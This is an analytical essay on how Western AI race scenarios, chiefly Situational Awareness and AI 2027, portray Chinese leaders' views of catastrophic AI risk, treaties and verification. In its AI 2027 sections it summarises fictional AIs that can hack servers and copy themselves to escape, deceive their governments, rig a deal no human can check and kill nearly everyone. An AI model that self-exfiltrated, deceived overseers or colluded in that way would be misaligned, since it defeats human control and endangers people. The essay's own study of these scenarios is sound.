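# How Western AI race scenarios portray Chinese leaders' attitudes to catastrophic AI risk

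## What are the race scenarios, and what counts as an attitude to risk?

A race scenario is a published forecast, essay or strategy paper that describes the United States and China competing to build the most powerful artificial intelligence. Four widely read examples appeared between June 2024 and May 2026. They differ on many points, but each required a guess about how China's leaders see catastrophic AI risk, meaning the risk that AI causes mass death or permanently takes power out of human hands. Much of their advice for the United States depends on that guess.

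### The texts

The oldest is *Situational Awareness* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner. He had worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on the team studying how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. By the time Axios summarised the essay in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he had founded an investment firm focused on advanced AI. In the 165-page essay, Aschenbrenner argues that the United States must stay ahead of China and protect its laboratories from Chinese spies, and he expects the US government to have its own AI project by 2027 or 2028. He says he drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip.

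Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data, at the time. The paper is written for national security readers and borrows heavily from nuclear strategy. Its best-known idea is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which each state expects its rivals to sabotage any of its AI projects that threaten them.

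*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a story that runs month by month from mid-2025, with a fictional American company, OpenBrain, ahead of a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the content with three co-authors, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to be more fun to read. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the arrival of advanced AI, and on comments from more than 100 people.

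The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing and its AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down for a while and humanity survives. The authors wrote the racing ending first and think it more likely. They wanted a wide audience. Rodriguez and Cox, writing in August 2026 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, report that the story has had millions of readers, including Vice President Vance.

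The newest of the four is *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, published on 14 May 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and has a commercial stake in the outcome. The paper describes two futures. In one, America tightens its controls on chip exports and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's by 2028. In the other, it doesn't, and the two countries are about level. The paper is intended for American policymakers and ends with recommendations for them. Anthropic is wary of the word "race" because it thinks the word falsely suggests a finish line, but it later describes the contest as "in large part a race for compute".

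Two companion pieces are also relevant. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on AI's dangers that runs to about 20,000 words, according to Kahn (2026), *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a sequel, *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay the most powerful AI for about a decade.

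### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The race scenarios project a short step from AGI to superintelligence, because once AI systems do the research that improves AI, each advance can speed up the next. This rapid acceleration is called an intelligence explosion.

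Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if all those copies sped up AI research only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year. Aschenbrenner also compresses a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less, and *AI 2027* goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about the same time. If that is right, a lead of a few months is very large, which is why the authors worry so much about who is a few months ahead.

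Compute is the processing power, mostly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI. American companies design the most capable chips and the US government restricts their sale to China, so Anthropic sees compute as America's main advantage. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. In *AI 2027* the weights are a file of several terabytes on a guarded server. Anyone who copies the file gets the model without paying to train it, so a country can lose much of a lead it built over years to a single theft.

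Misalignment is easily confused with loss of control. An AI is misaligned if its goals differ from those its developers meant to give it. Loss of control is an outcome in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 defines it more strictly, as AI operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition.

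*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that misalignment is only one of many ways to reach that outcome, although the literature tends to discuss the two together. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a few others. Companies and armies might come to depend on AI so heavily that switching it off would ruin them, one person might release a dangerous system on purpose, or automated research might advance faster than its safeguards.

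The difference affects how to interpret politicians' statements. An official who promises to keep AI under human control may be thinking about dependence or sabotage, and may have no opinion about misalignment.

### Four meanings of "taking the risk seriously"

People often ask whether Beijing takes AI risk seriously. Taking it seriously can mean at least four things, and some of them can be true of a government without the others.

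Risk awareness is believing that a catastrophe from AI is possible. It costs nothing, and by itself it predicts very little.

Risk tolerance is the chance of catastrophe an actor will accept to gain something else, or to avoid losing it. Hendrycks and colleagues show how widely it can vary. Before the first atomic test, some Manhattan Project scientists feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what chance of that would be acceptable, and Compton answered three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They think officials in an AI race could reason the same way and accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. Ten per cent is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. People in both cases know the danger, but the alternative looks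 worse to some than to others. The passage is about officials in general and doesn't single out any country.

Readiness to accept limits means being willing to give something up, such as a training run or some secrecy, provided that others do too. Awareness of the risk doesn't guarantee this readiness, because a government may want the dangerous capability. Hendrycks and colleagues raise this objection to proposals to halt development once an AI can hack or operate on its own, because armed forces want AI with those abilities.

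The last is trust that the other side will keep its word. The same authors argue that without a way to check, each side would fear the other's secret work and carry on regardless of what it had signed.

Imagine a president who believes that building superintelligence carries a one in five chance of killing everyone. He would happily sign a ban, but he is certain that a rival country would cheat and build it in secret. The rival's project would carry the same risk of killing everyone, including his own citizens, and if they survived, the rival would rule the world. Stopping would therefore make him no safer, and he would probably lose his country, so he races even though he is terrified. If inspectors he trusted were in the rival's data centres, he would stop, though he would be just as frightened as before.

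Signing a ban would also be weak evidence that a leader worries about catastrophic risk. A leader who thinks superintelligence is science fiction might sign one in return for a trade concession.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) contains a version in which the United States makes the decision. In this hypothetical, Washington thinks its own superintelligence would have a 10% chance of escaping control and threatening human survival. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China builds one, which it would consider just as bad whether the Chinese system escaped or obeyed. Building then looks safer than waiting, as long as Washington puts the chance of China building one above 10%. A government could reach that conclusion even if it was very afraid of the technology.

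The larger claim in *The Manhattan Trap* is that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because superintelligence is so dangerous. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so trust doesn't help. In a trust dilemma, both sides like mutual restraint best, and each wants to race only if it expects the other to. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects. This classification depends on an assumption about preferences. If the leaders of either country would rather win than have both sides stop, the race is not a trust dilemma, and inspections would not make it one.

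### Why the guess about Beijing matters

Whether a treaty could work depends on what Chinese leaders would do after signing it, and if there were no treaty, America's ability to slow down safely would depend on how they responded to the slowdown.

*AI 2027* is the clearest case. At its turning point, a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to pause after OpenBrain's AI shows signs of misalignment, with China only a few months behind. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland recalled that the team spent a while trying to write a happy ending in which solving the problem took longer than two or three months, but couldn't produce a realistic one because the geopolitical assumptions were too implausible. The length of the pause that saves humanity therefore owes a lot to how much time the team thought a rival would allow, and the story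 could have included a longer pause if Chinese leaders had been more patient or more cautious.

In Aschenbrenner's introduction, the lucky outcome is "an all-out race with the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, and the unlucky one is all-out war. Neither outcome easily accommodates Chinese leaders who would accept verified limits. MAIM works only if Chinese leaders are alarmed enough by an American superintelligence project to attack it, and hold back from their own bid for dominance when America threatens to attack theirs.

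Anthropic holds that safety talks with China go best when America has a large lead. That is partly a prediction that people in China will bargain when they are losing, rather than gamble on a desperate attempt to catch up. The company also warns that a close race would push AI firms in both countries to release models without proper safety measures, which is a claim about how much risk both Americans and Chinese will tolerate under pressure.

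*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) dissents by questioning whether China is racing to superintelligence, since only Washington so far appears to be promoting the story of such a race. If that is correct, an American government that cut corners to stay ahead would be accepting a risk of catastrophe to beat a country that wasn't racing.

### Forecast, worst case or story device

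An author may give a Chinese leader a motive because the author believes it is the real one, because it is doubtful but too dangerous for a planner to ignore, or because the plot needs it. The first is a forecast, which needs evidence that the motive is likelier than the alternatives. The second is a worst case, which needs much less evidence. The motive has to be possible and able to do great harm, and preparing for it mustn't help to bring it about. The third is a story device, which needs no evidence, but nobody should cite it as evidence about China.

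Anthropic calls both of its futures hypothetical and uses them to show where today's policies might lead, so the bad one is closer to a warning than a prediction. *AI 2027* is harder to classify because Kokotajlo and colleagues state that their goal is predictive accuracy but also concede in the full text that "much of this is guesswork". Lifland told AXRP that on the big points, such as misalignment and government involvement, the team wrote down roughly what it thought most likely, then filled in details it knew were individually improbable. For example, he gave the particular goals that the story assigns to its AI a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%.

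A realistic forecast should include some improbable events. Lifland gives the example of a wild development with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always picks the most likely event will leave it out every month, even though it has about a two in three chance of happening at least once over three years. A dramatic Chinese move in the story may therefore represent many possible dramatic moves, each unlikely on its own.

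Other choices had more to do with convenience. While the team was writing, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028. Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year and "because it would be annoying to change".

The AI Futures Project's *About Us* explains that the project's tabletop exercise starts in April 2027 because that is the last point in the story that feels close to a robust prediction. China steals OpenBrain's model weights before then, in February 2027, but its bargaining with the United States comes later and so deserves less weight as a forecast of Chinese behaviour.

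*AI 2040* also leaves unclear whether China's consent to a deal is a prediction or a hope. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), announcing *AI 2040*, call it a recommendation and credit the delay to decisive action by both the American and the Chinese governments. If it is a recommendation, it needs to show only that Chinese consent is plausible enough to aim for. But Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a scenario in which America makes only good choices while everyone else behaves naturally, which includes trying to thwart America when they would gain from it. If China is behaving naturally when it signs, then its signature is a prediction about Chinese leaders and needs evidence to support it.

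## What does Situational Awareness say Chinese leaders want?

Aschenbrenner discusses China mostly in one chapter, "The Free World Must Prevail". He says almost nothing there about what Chinese leaders think of AI today, because he assumes they haven't understood it yet. Instead, he predicts what they will want once they do. He was franker about how little he knew in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), on the day the essay came out.

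### The awakening

Aschenbrenner expects the Party to "wake up" to AGI for the same reasons as the US government. He predicts that models will make dramatic leaps every year, AI will start to automate software engineering, and some companies will be worth $10 trillion. Officials in both countries will then realise what falling behind would do to their country's power. He cites Google as a precedent, because it looked far behind when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 but was a serious competitor a year and a half later.

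Patel asked why a 60-year-old Party official would look at a better office assistant and redirect a whole country's energy into data centres. Aschenbrenner compared the situation to Covid, which most of the world ignored in February 2020 before taking extreme measures soon afterwards. He didn't say when governments would start to take AI seriously, but thought it mattered a lot whether they did so two years before an intelligence explosion or in the middle of one.

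*Situational Awareness* argues that once China's leaders recognise the importance of AI, China would catch up by building more than the United States and stealing what it couldn't invent. In a decade China added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and Aschenbrenner expects power to limit the largest clusters more than chips will. He estimates that Huawei's AI chip is only two to three times worse value than Nvidia's equivalent, an extra cost that a determined government could afford.

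Theft matters even more to the argument. *Situational Awareness* says that America's better algorithms could soon be worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger, but that the laboratories guard them so badly that Chinese spies could steal them. Spies could also steal the weights of an automated AI researcher, which China could use to start its own intelligence explosion. A later chapter, *IV. The Project*, says that private AI efforts "might as well be directly delivering superintelligence to the CCP".

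All this concerns what China could do, and Aschenbrenner says much less about whether it would. He tells Americans to assume an all-out Chinese effort, which is worst-case planning, but he also predicts one. That prediction depends on Beijing reacting much as Washington does, and Washington hasn't reacted as he predicted. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blogger's audit of the essay from May 2026, found most of the technology predictions on track. But the American laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and no coalition of democracies had formed.

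Some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines run to 2028 or later, so he may yet be right. But if two years of rapid progress moved Washington less than he predicted, they give little reason to be confident about Beijing. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing for other kinds of progress, partly because of Beijing's policy focus.

### Why he wants a lead

In the Gulf War of 1991, an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive, because the AI would do decades of weapons research in that time. The leading country might even be able to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could use them.

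A dictator with that power could also make his rule permanent. His robot soldiers and police would never disobey, and his AIs could watch every citizen and detect nearly every lie. Past dictatorships were vulnerable to coups, revolts and doubters who rose through the ranks. Aschenbrenner told Patel that with superintelligence, someone like Gorbachev would never have come to power.

He doesn't claim that Chinese leaders are planning this. "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP", he writes, and then lists its abuses. He allows that the Party might behave responsibly even with superintelligence, but he doesn't want to rely on it. In the interview he added that China sees itself as on a historic mission of national rejuvenation, and that the race could decide whether the Party survives. The Chinese leaders he portrays therefore want national power and their own survival, and fear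 falling behind, a description that would fit most great powers.

The lead Aschenbrenner wants for the democracies is also his plan for safety. He argues that America might need to delay for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure it could control its AI, which it could do with a two-year lead but not with a two-month one.

### The sentences about caution

Only a few sentences in the chapter concern how careful Chinese leaders would be. In one, Aschenbrenner writes that if China had stolen an automated researcher, it could overtake America if it were willing to apply less caution, "both good caution, and unreasonable regulation and delay". Skipping pointless paperwork would speed a country up without reducing safety, but a country that also skipped its checks for misalignment might lose control of the AI.

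The sentence begins with "if", and he gives no reason to think that Chinese leaders tolerate more risk than American ones. When he described to Patel a race with a three-month gap, he dropped the "if" and said the Chinese were "willing to throw all caution to the wind". But *Situational Awareness* expects the same recklessness from the United States, which with only a two-month lead would "almost certainly race, no holds barred", for fear of a Chinese intelligence explosion. In his account, leaders become reckless because the race is close, so it is a misreading to cite the essay as evidence that Beijing is more careless than Washington.

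In another sentence, Aschenbrenner raises the opposite possibility, that the Party might decide AI threatens its rule and "impose stifling regulation". The Party would be afraid for itself rather than for humanity, but the regulation could slow AI just as much. He says only that he wouldn't count on it, which is reasonable for planning but too quick for a forecast. He told Patel that an American AI company with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the US government, and a party that cares so much about control would surely have the same thought about Chinese companies. It might respond by taking over their work rather than slowing it down, but he doesn't discuss which is more likely.

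Aschenbrenner also gives little weight to scientists' worries. Patel suggested that China's AI researchers, many of them partly Westernised, might listen to warnings about superintelligence and refuse to hand it to Xi Jinping. Aschenbrenner asked, "Will they be in charge though?" He expects American and Chinese researchers to lose their influence to politicians and generals, as the Manhattan Project's physicists did once the bomb worked. If so, we can infer little about what China will do from its scientists' awareness of the risks.

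Aschenbrenner said he found China "impenetrable" and was "really uncertain" how seriously it was taking AGI. He had one story, which he had heard from another researcher and couldn't vouch for. A Chinese scientist at a conference had said he was the most senior person in his field whom the authorities would let leave the country. A government might impose such a rule because it was racing to AGI, or just because it was secretive.

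### Why understanding the danger might not help

Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because he thinks a government can't learn about the danger of AI without also learning about its power. A leader who believes that AI might escape control and kill everyone must also believe that it will be enormously powerful. That leader will see that a rival could use it to dominate the world, and that being months behind could mean being behind for ever. People who want a treaty often hope that leaders will agree to stop once they understand the danger, but by the time both governments are frightened enough to sign, each has a strong reason to cheat and knows that the other does too.

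If that's right, America is better off while Chinese leaders don't understand AGI, and explaining the danger to them could backfire. Aschenbrenner told Patel that he had thought hard about whether the essay would alert them. He published it because the idea was already circulating and he thought it was essential to alert the democracies.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They think that if the leading AI nations come to understand the risks of a race, cooperation is "far from unrealistic". They present the choice as a set of payoffs and revise it three times as their argument proceeds. Higher numbers are better for the country concerned, and only their order is meant to matter much.

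| What happens | The case for racing | After counting the risks of a race | After doubting that the winner would dominate | After adding the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs in the first column make a prisoner's dilemma, and those in the last a trust dilemma, as in *The Manhattan Trap*.

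I don't think this supports Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's conclusion as much as they hope. In the third column, racing is still never worse than holding back. It's equally good if the rival holds back (3 against 3) and better if the rival races (1 against 0), so a nervous government would race. Only the rise from 3 to 5 changes that, and they justify it by the good that cooperation and deterrence would do. That assumes agreements would work, which Aschenbrenner disputes.

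They mostly set aside a stronger argument, that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. A leader who thought so might prefer letting the rival win to having both countries race. The bottom two rows would then change places, and holding back would be at least as good as racing, whatever the rival did. But the leader would have to be very sure that a second racer made extinction much more likely, since a rival racing alone could also lose control of its AI.

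Aschenbrenner's argument therefore depends on Chinese leaders being confident that they could control the AI they built, since winning would be worth little if they expected to lose control of it. He told Patel that alignment was hard but solvable, and the Chinese leaders he imagines seem to share his optimism, though real ones might not. He has shown that a leader can fear AI and race anyway, but it doesn't follow that fear makes racing more likely.

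A rival's decision to race is not fixed in advance either. Aschenbrenner treats it as close to inevitable, and Situational Awareness' *V. Parting Thoughts* opens with the physicist James Chadwick remembering how he realised in 1941 that some country was bound to build the bomb. But the German bomb project was years behind the American one, as Aschenbrenner himself told Patel. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no country is certain to race and that each is more likely to race if it sees the other doing so. In 2025 they saw no AGI race under way, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers published their model weights. They take no position on what to do about a rival who would race regardless.

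Liu and Widder write in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (2026) that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were expected by November 2026 to continue a dialogue on AI, or "superintelligence", as the White House calls it. This suggests that leaders who have heard of superintelligence will at least talk to each other. It is only weak evidence against Aschenbrenner, because he predicted that treaties would fail, not that nobody would discuss them.

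### How easily could a country cheat?

His other argument against a treaty comes from the history of arms control. He told Patel that cheating hardly mattered when the nuclear powers cut their arsenals from about 60,000 warheads to 10,000, because even if one side had secretly built another 10,000, both could still have destroyed each other. An agreement to have no nuclear weapons would be much less stable, he said, because the first country to build one would have a huge advantage. His example was Germany, which built a modern air force in a crash programme between the wars, when other European states had disarmed.

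Aschenbrenner thinks an agreement to stop just short of superintelligence would be like an agreement to have no nuclear weapons. If a three-month head start is enough to win, a country could start an intelligence explosion in secret and be unbeatable before anyone responded. He calls this "breakout". Even a government that didn't want to cheat would worry that its rival was cheating.

Much depends on whether a three-month lead would be decisive. *Situational Awareness* calls it only "plausible" that a lead of months could be, and only if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner told Patel he was pretty confident about the effect of a two-year lead, but less sure how early a decisive advantage would arrive. If it takes two years, the other side has time to notice and react. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that dominating a rival may require AI that is many steps ahead, and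 that the rival could steal the leader's model weights or sabotage its data centres before the gap became that wide.

Patel objected that other countries could watch for cheating. They can use satellites to see data centres and estimate their power use. Unlike nuclear submarines, data centres can't move, so a missile could destroy one whose owner broke the agreement. Aschenbrenner replied that this vulnerability was dangerous, since a country about to lose the race would be tempted to strike first. America might have to protect its data centres by threatening nuclear retaliation.

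That's a good reason to fear a race, but it doesn't answer the objection. If inspectors can spot a cheater and its rivals can destroy what it is building, cheating becomes less attractive. The largest cluster Situational Awareness predicts would use 100 gigawatts, over a fifth of American electricity production, and would be very hard to hide.

He could have given a better reply using other things he said in the interview. A country might be able to cheat without building anything new, by running automated AI researchers on chips it already owned to start an intelligence explosion. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a data centre was training a new model or serving customers, because satellite images would show the same buildings using the same amount of power.

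Situational Awareness estimates that algorithms are also improving about threefold a year, or half an order of magnitude. At that rate, a job that takes 10 gigawatts of chips today would take a tenth of a gigawatt in four years. A treaty would probably need inspectors inside the data centres and limits that tightened every year.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede much of this. They accept that better algorithms could make monitoring harder, though they think frontier AI may still need large clusters that are relatively easy to watch. They think enforcement would have to be very strong, perhaps responding even to small violations, and they know of few concrete proposals beyond severe economic sanctions. They also decline to estimate how likely cooperation is. Their paper doesn't rule out Aschenbrenner's fallback claim that the odds of a good enough agreement "seem slim".

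His argument against a treaty applies to deals to stop or slow down on the brink of superintelligence, but not to every agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also propose joint research on safety techniques and on preventing misuse. A country that secretly abandoned joint safety research wouldn't gain global dominance, so such agreements could hold even if a country cheated, although they wouldn't end the race.

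Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, disputes the timeline instead, arguing that if AGI were a decade away rather than three years, there would be time for "geopolitical trust-building" and governments wouldn't need to take desperate measures. Most of that critique relied on what GPT-4 couldn't do and is now outdated. But Kannegieter also warns that leaders who think a contest is existential and nearly over can justify almost anything, which remains true however fast AI advances. That danger is also a reason to start building trust early, when a few months' lead matters less.

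### The deal he would offer

Aschenbrenner wants an agreement with China, but only once it's clear that the United States will win. The United States would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. In the version he described to Patel, China could have only a fixed proportion of the world's compute, "enforced with opposing AIs or whatever", and would get its "slice of the galaxy".

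He expects the Chinese to accept because they will know they can't win and will be "very scared of what's going to happen". He expects the Americans to be scared too. So even in his account, fear can help produce an agreement, as long as nobody doubts who is ahead.

China would have to trust a promise from America just as America was about to become overwhelmingly powerful. When Patel questioned whether that promise could be credible, Aschenbrenner answered that AIs would help to enforce it. But if AIs can enforce limits on compute after America has won, perhaps slightly weaker ones could check compliance with a treaty before then. In his defence, the winner needs less proof that others are complying, because a cheater who is years behind can't catch up quickly, although the loser needs more proof that the winner is keeping its word.

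Chinese leaders would also receive the offer just as they learned that they had lost, when they would have most reason to attack. Aschenbrenner recognises this, and hopes the deal will prevent "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage. When Patel asked why China wouldn't invade Taiwan or blow up a data centre in Arizona first, Aschenbrenner conceded that it might.

Aschenbrenner's plan needs Chinese leaders who would risk losing control of superintelligence to avoid falling behind, but who would bargain calmly rather than attack if they fell behind anyway. Leaders could hold both attitudes, since a race offers some chance of victory and an attack on a nuclear-armed superpower may offer none. But he gives no evidence that Chinese leaders see it that way.

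## How do Chinese leaders act in AI 2027?

Aschenbrenner predicted that Chinese leaders would recognize the importance of AGI and race for it, but he said little about the decisions they would face. In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues had to invent those decisions because China appears throughout the story. They characterize the leaders only thinly. The General Secretary, who heads the Communist Party, appears as an individual only twice, and elsewhere the story refers to "China", "the CCP" or unnamed hawks and doves. Readers can still follow what these leaders know and want at each point. They steal, and they consider starting a war. They are also keener on a treaty than the Americans are, and in one of the two endings the General Secretary is very frightened of AI.

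Much of what Chinese leaders do depends on how far China is behind the United States. The last column of the table shows how many times faster research on algorithms goes with AI's help than without it.

| Date in the story | AI compute | DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China has 12% of the world's total | Six months | OpenBrain 1.5 |
| August 2027 | China 10%, OpenBrain 20%, all American companies 70% | Two months | OpenBrain 25, DeepCent 10 |
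| November 2027, race ending | No new figure | Three months | No figure for DeepCent |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | OpenBrain 50%, five times DeepCent's | Roughly level | No figure for DeepCent |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | No new figure | Slightly behind | OpenBrain 200, DeepCent 150 |

Between mid-2026 and August 2027, China's lag behind OpenBrain shrinks from six months to two, but China falls further behind in research progress because AI speeds up OpenBrain's work so much. In 2026, six months of OpenBrain's research is worth about nine months of unaided human work. In the summer of 2027, as the speed-up rises from 10 times to 25, two months is worth roughly two to four years. The Chinese grow more desperate as a result.

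### From reluctance to theft

In AI 2027, China's General Secretary has long hoped to build the country's future on manufacturing and avoid American "post-industrial decadence", and he is suspicious of software companies. In mid-2026, hawks in the Party warn him that he can't ignore the race to AGI any longer, and he commits to the big AI push he had been trying to avoid. He had resisted because he thinks software is the wrong basis for an economy, not because of safety concerns, so the hawks can win him over without discussing whether AI is dangerous. Mid-2026 has now passed, so this part of the scenario can be checked against the public record.

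He then nationalises Chinese AI research in stages. Companies start by sharing ideas, and over the next year the best researchers merge into a collective led by DeepCent. China builds a huge new data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with secure housing for the researchers, and sends over 80% of its new AI chips there. Other Party members are already discussing a blockade or invasion of Taiwan to take away the West's advantage in chips.

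Centralising doesn't give China more chips, though, and its weaker models are slowing its research. Its intelligence agencies think they can steal OpenBrain's model weights, but perhaps only once, since OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. The leaders have to choose between stealing Agent-1, OpenBrain's current model, and waiting for a better one that they may not be able to steal. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2. Using an insider's credentials, the thieves copy a piece of the weights from each of 25 servers in under two hours.

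AI 2027 has no scene in which anyone in Beijing asks whether Agent-2, the stolen model, is safe to run. At this point, the danger they have in mind is losing the race. Yet OpenBrain's safety team had found in January that Agent-2 might be able to survive on its own if it escaped, by hacking into servers, copying itself and avoiding detection. Chinese spies were among the few people who knew what the model could do. The finding showed only that Agent-2 had the ability, and OpenBrain keeps using the model too, so the Chinese aren't being more careless than the Americans.

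The US President retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage because DeepCent has cut its main site off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. Each government now has proof that the other will attack its AI projects, which matters a year later when one of them tries to warn the other about its AI.

### Doves who would rather steal

By August 2027 both governments have realised that an intelligence explosion is under way. The Chinese leaders conclude that a small gap in AI will soon become a critical military gap. DeepCent's research is going half as fast as OpenBrain's, mainly for lack of compute, and new American export controls will probably widen DeepCent's lag. China has also lost its last spy in OpenBrain, so it will have to train its own models.

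The doves want to try harder to steal the weights again, perhaps by getting people inside an American data centre. The hawks want to move against Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC produces more than 80% of America's AI chips. Neither faction suggests slowing down or mentions that China might lose control of the AI it is building.

The American discussion that month is just as warlike, since the White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. But the President also wonders whether the AIs are really on America's side, and a small group of officials plans for an AI that goes rogue. As far as the scenario shows, the Americans become aware of misalignment before the Chinese do.

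Chinese leaders are more willing than American officials to accept limits on AI. They approach US diplomats about arms control but get nowhere, because American officials would rather increase their lead. AI 2027 attributes China's interest in a treaty to fear of losing the race, and gives no sign here that its leaders fear AI itself.

In October a whistleblower tells the *New York Times* that OpenBrain's latest model, Agent-4, may be misaligned. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and China, India, Israel and Russia join them. *AI 2027* doesn't give China's reasons. An American official would have good reason to be suspicious of the demand. A pause would stop OpenBrain while DeepCent was two months behind, so Beijing would lose little by asking for one, and Chinese and Russian propaganda bots have spent years trying to turn Americans against AI.

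But China's offer could be worth taking even if it is self-interested. When OpenBrain's oversight committee meets that month to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, the people who want to continue dismiss a last-minute treaty with China as extreme and unlikely. Nobody at the meeting suggests finding out what China would agree to, even though it has just joined the calls for a pause.

### The race ending: a frightened leader

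In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. By November, DeepCent is three months behind and China is desperate for a mutual slowdown. The General Secretary, in his second appearance, fears that a sufficiently advanced American AI could easily overthrow his government. Chinese safety researchers' arguments about misalignment have also left him "genuinely scared". He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause, and most of the American public wants to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop when he is winning, and he agrees.

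Unusually for a story about an AI race, the Chinese leader listens to his safety researchers, while the American President listens to the company that stands to gain. Aschenbrenner had doubted that Chinese scientists would have much influence once politicians took charge, but in AI 2027 they persuade the country's leader.

It is hard to tell how much the Chinese leader's concern about catastrophic AI risk affects his decisions. A leader who feared only regime change would want the same treaty, so we can't separate the two motives from his actions. AI 2027 also doesn't say what he offered, so we can't judge how much he would give up for safety.

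China carries on building AI after the refusal, and AI 2027 never mentions the General Secretary's fear again. By early 2028 China has DeepCent-2, which is mildly superhuman and misaligned. American and Chinese AIs each tell their own government that the other country is preparing terrifying weapons, and both countries put AI in charge of new factories. In 2029, about two years after the General Secretary asked for a treaty, the two governments agree to replace their AIs with a single one designed to look after both countries. No human is able to check the deal, and the AIs have rigged it in their own favour. In 2030 the new AI kills nearly everyone.

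AI 2027 doesn't mention the Chinese leader's fear of catastrophic AI risk, but I don't think this is a flaw in the plot. He races despite that fear because the American company OpenBrain would keep going even if China stopped, so stopping alone would gain him nothing.

### The slowdown ending: a wishful one

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and trains a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. As a result, DeepCent catches up by December. To protect OpenBrain, the President effectively closes the AGI projects of the five American companies trailing it and sells OpenBrain most of their compute, which raises its share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%.

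In AI 2027, the Chinese leaders fear that America will build a lead they can never close. Brilliant researchers could once make up for a shortage of chips, but AIs now do all the AI research in both countries, so the side with more chips has more researchers. The leaders want a mutual slowdown and consider going to war if they can't get one. They were already preparing to invade Taiwan.

This should be a good moment for a deal, since the two countries' AIs are about equally capable and both have been working on ways to check compliance. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe several such methods, including inspectors who could confirm that chips are switched off and tamper-resistant devices that could report what the chips are doing. Each side would assume that the other had hidden a few data centres, but this might not matter much at first, because a cluster with 5% of the old compute could do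 research only about 5% as fast.

The talks fail anyway because neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither believes the devices would stop the other from cheating, although engineers on both sides think the devices could work. The United States then tightens its export controls again.

In January 2028 DeepCent suspects that its model, DeepCent-1, is misaligned in the same way as Agent-4. It can't slow down without falling further behind, so it hopes for a remedy that works quickly and doesn't make the model much less capable. Hundreds of experts in both countries claim to have one. The field is so young that some experts will vouch for almost any method, especially one they developed themselves. The Party "succumbs to wishful thinking" and orders DeepCent to use one of these methods, which everyone present thinks will work. DeepCent knows even less about aligning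 AGI than OpenBrain did the previous August, when OpenBrain had about ten experienced specialists on its secret project.

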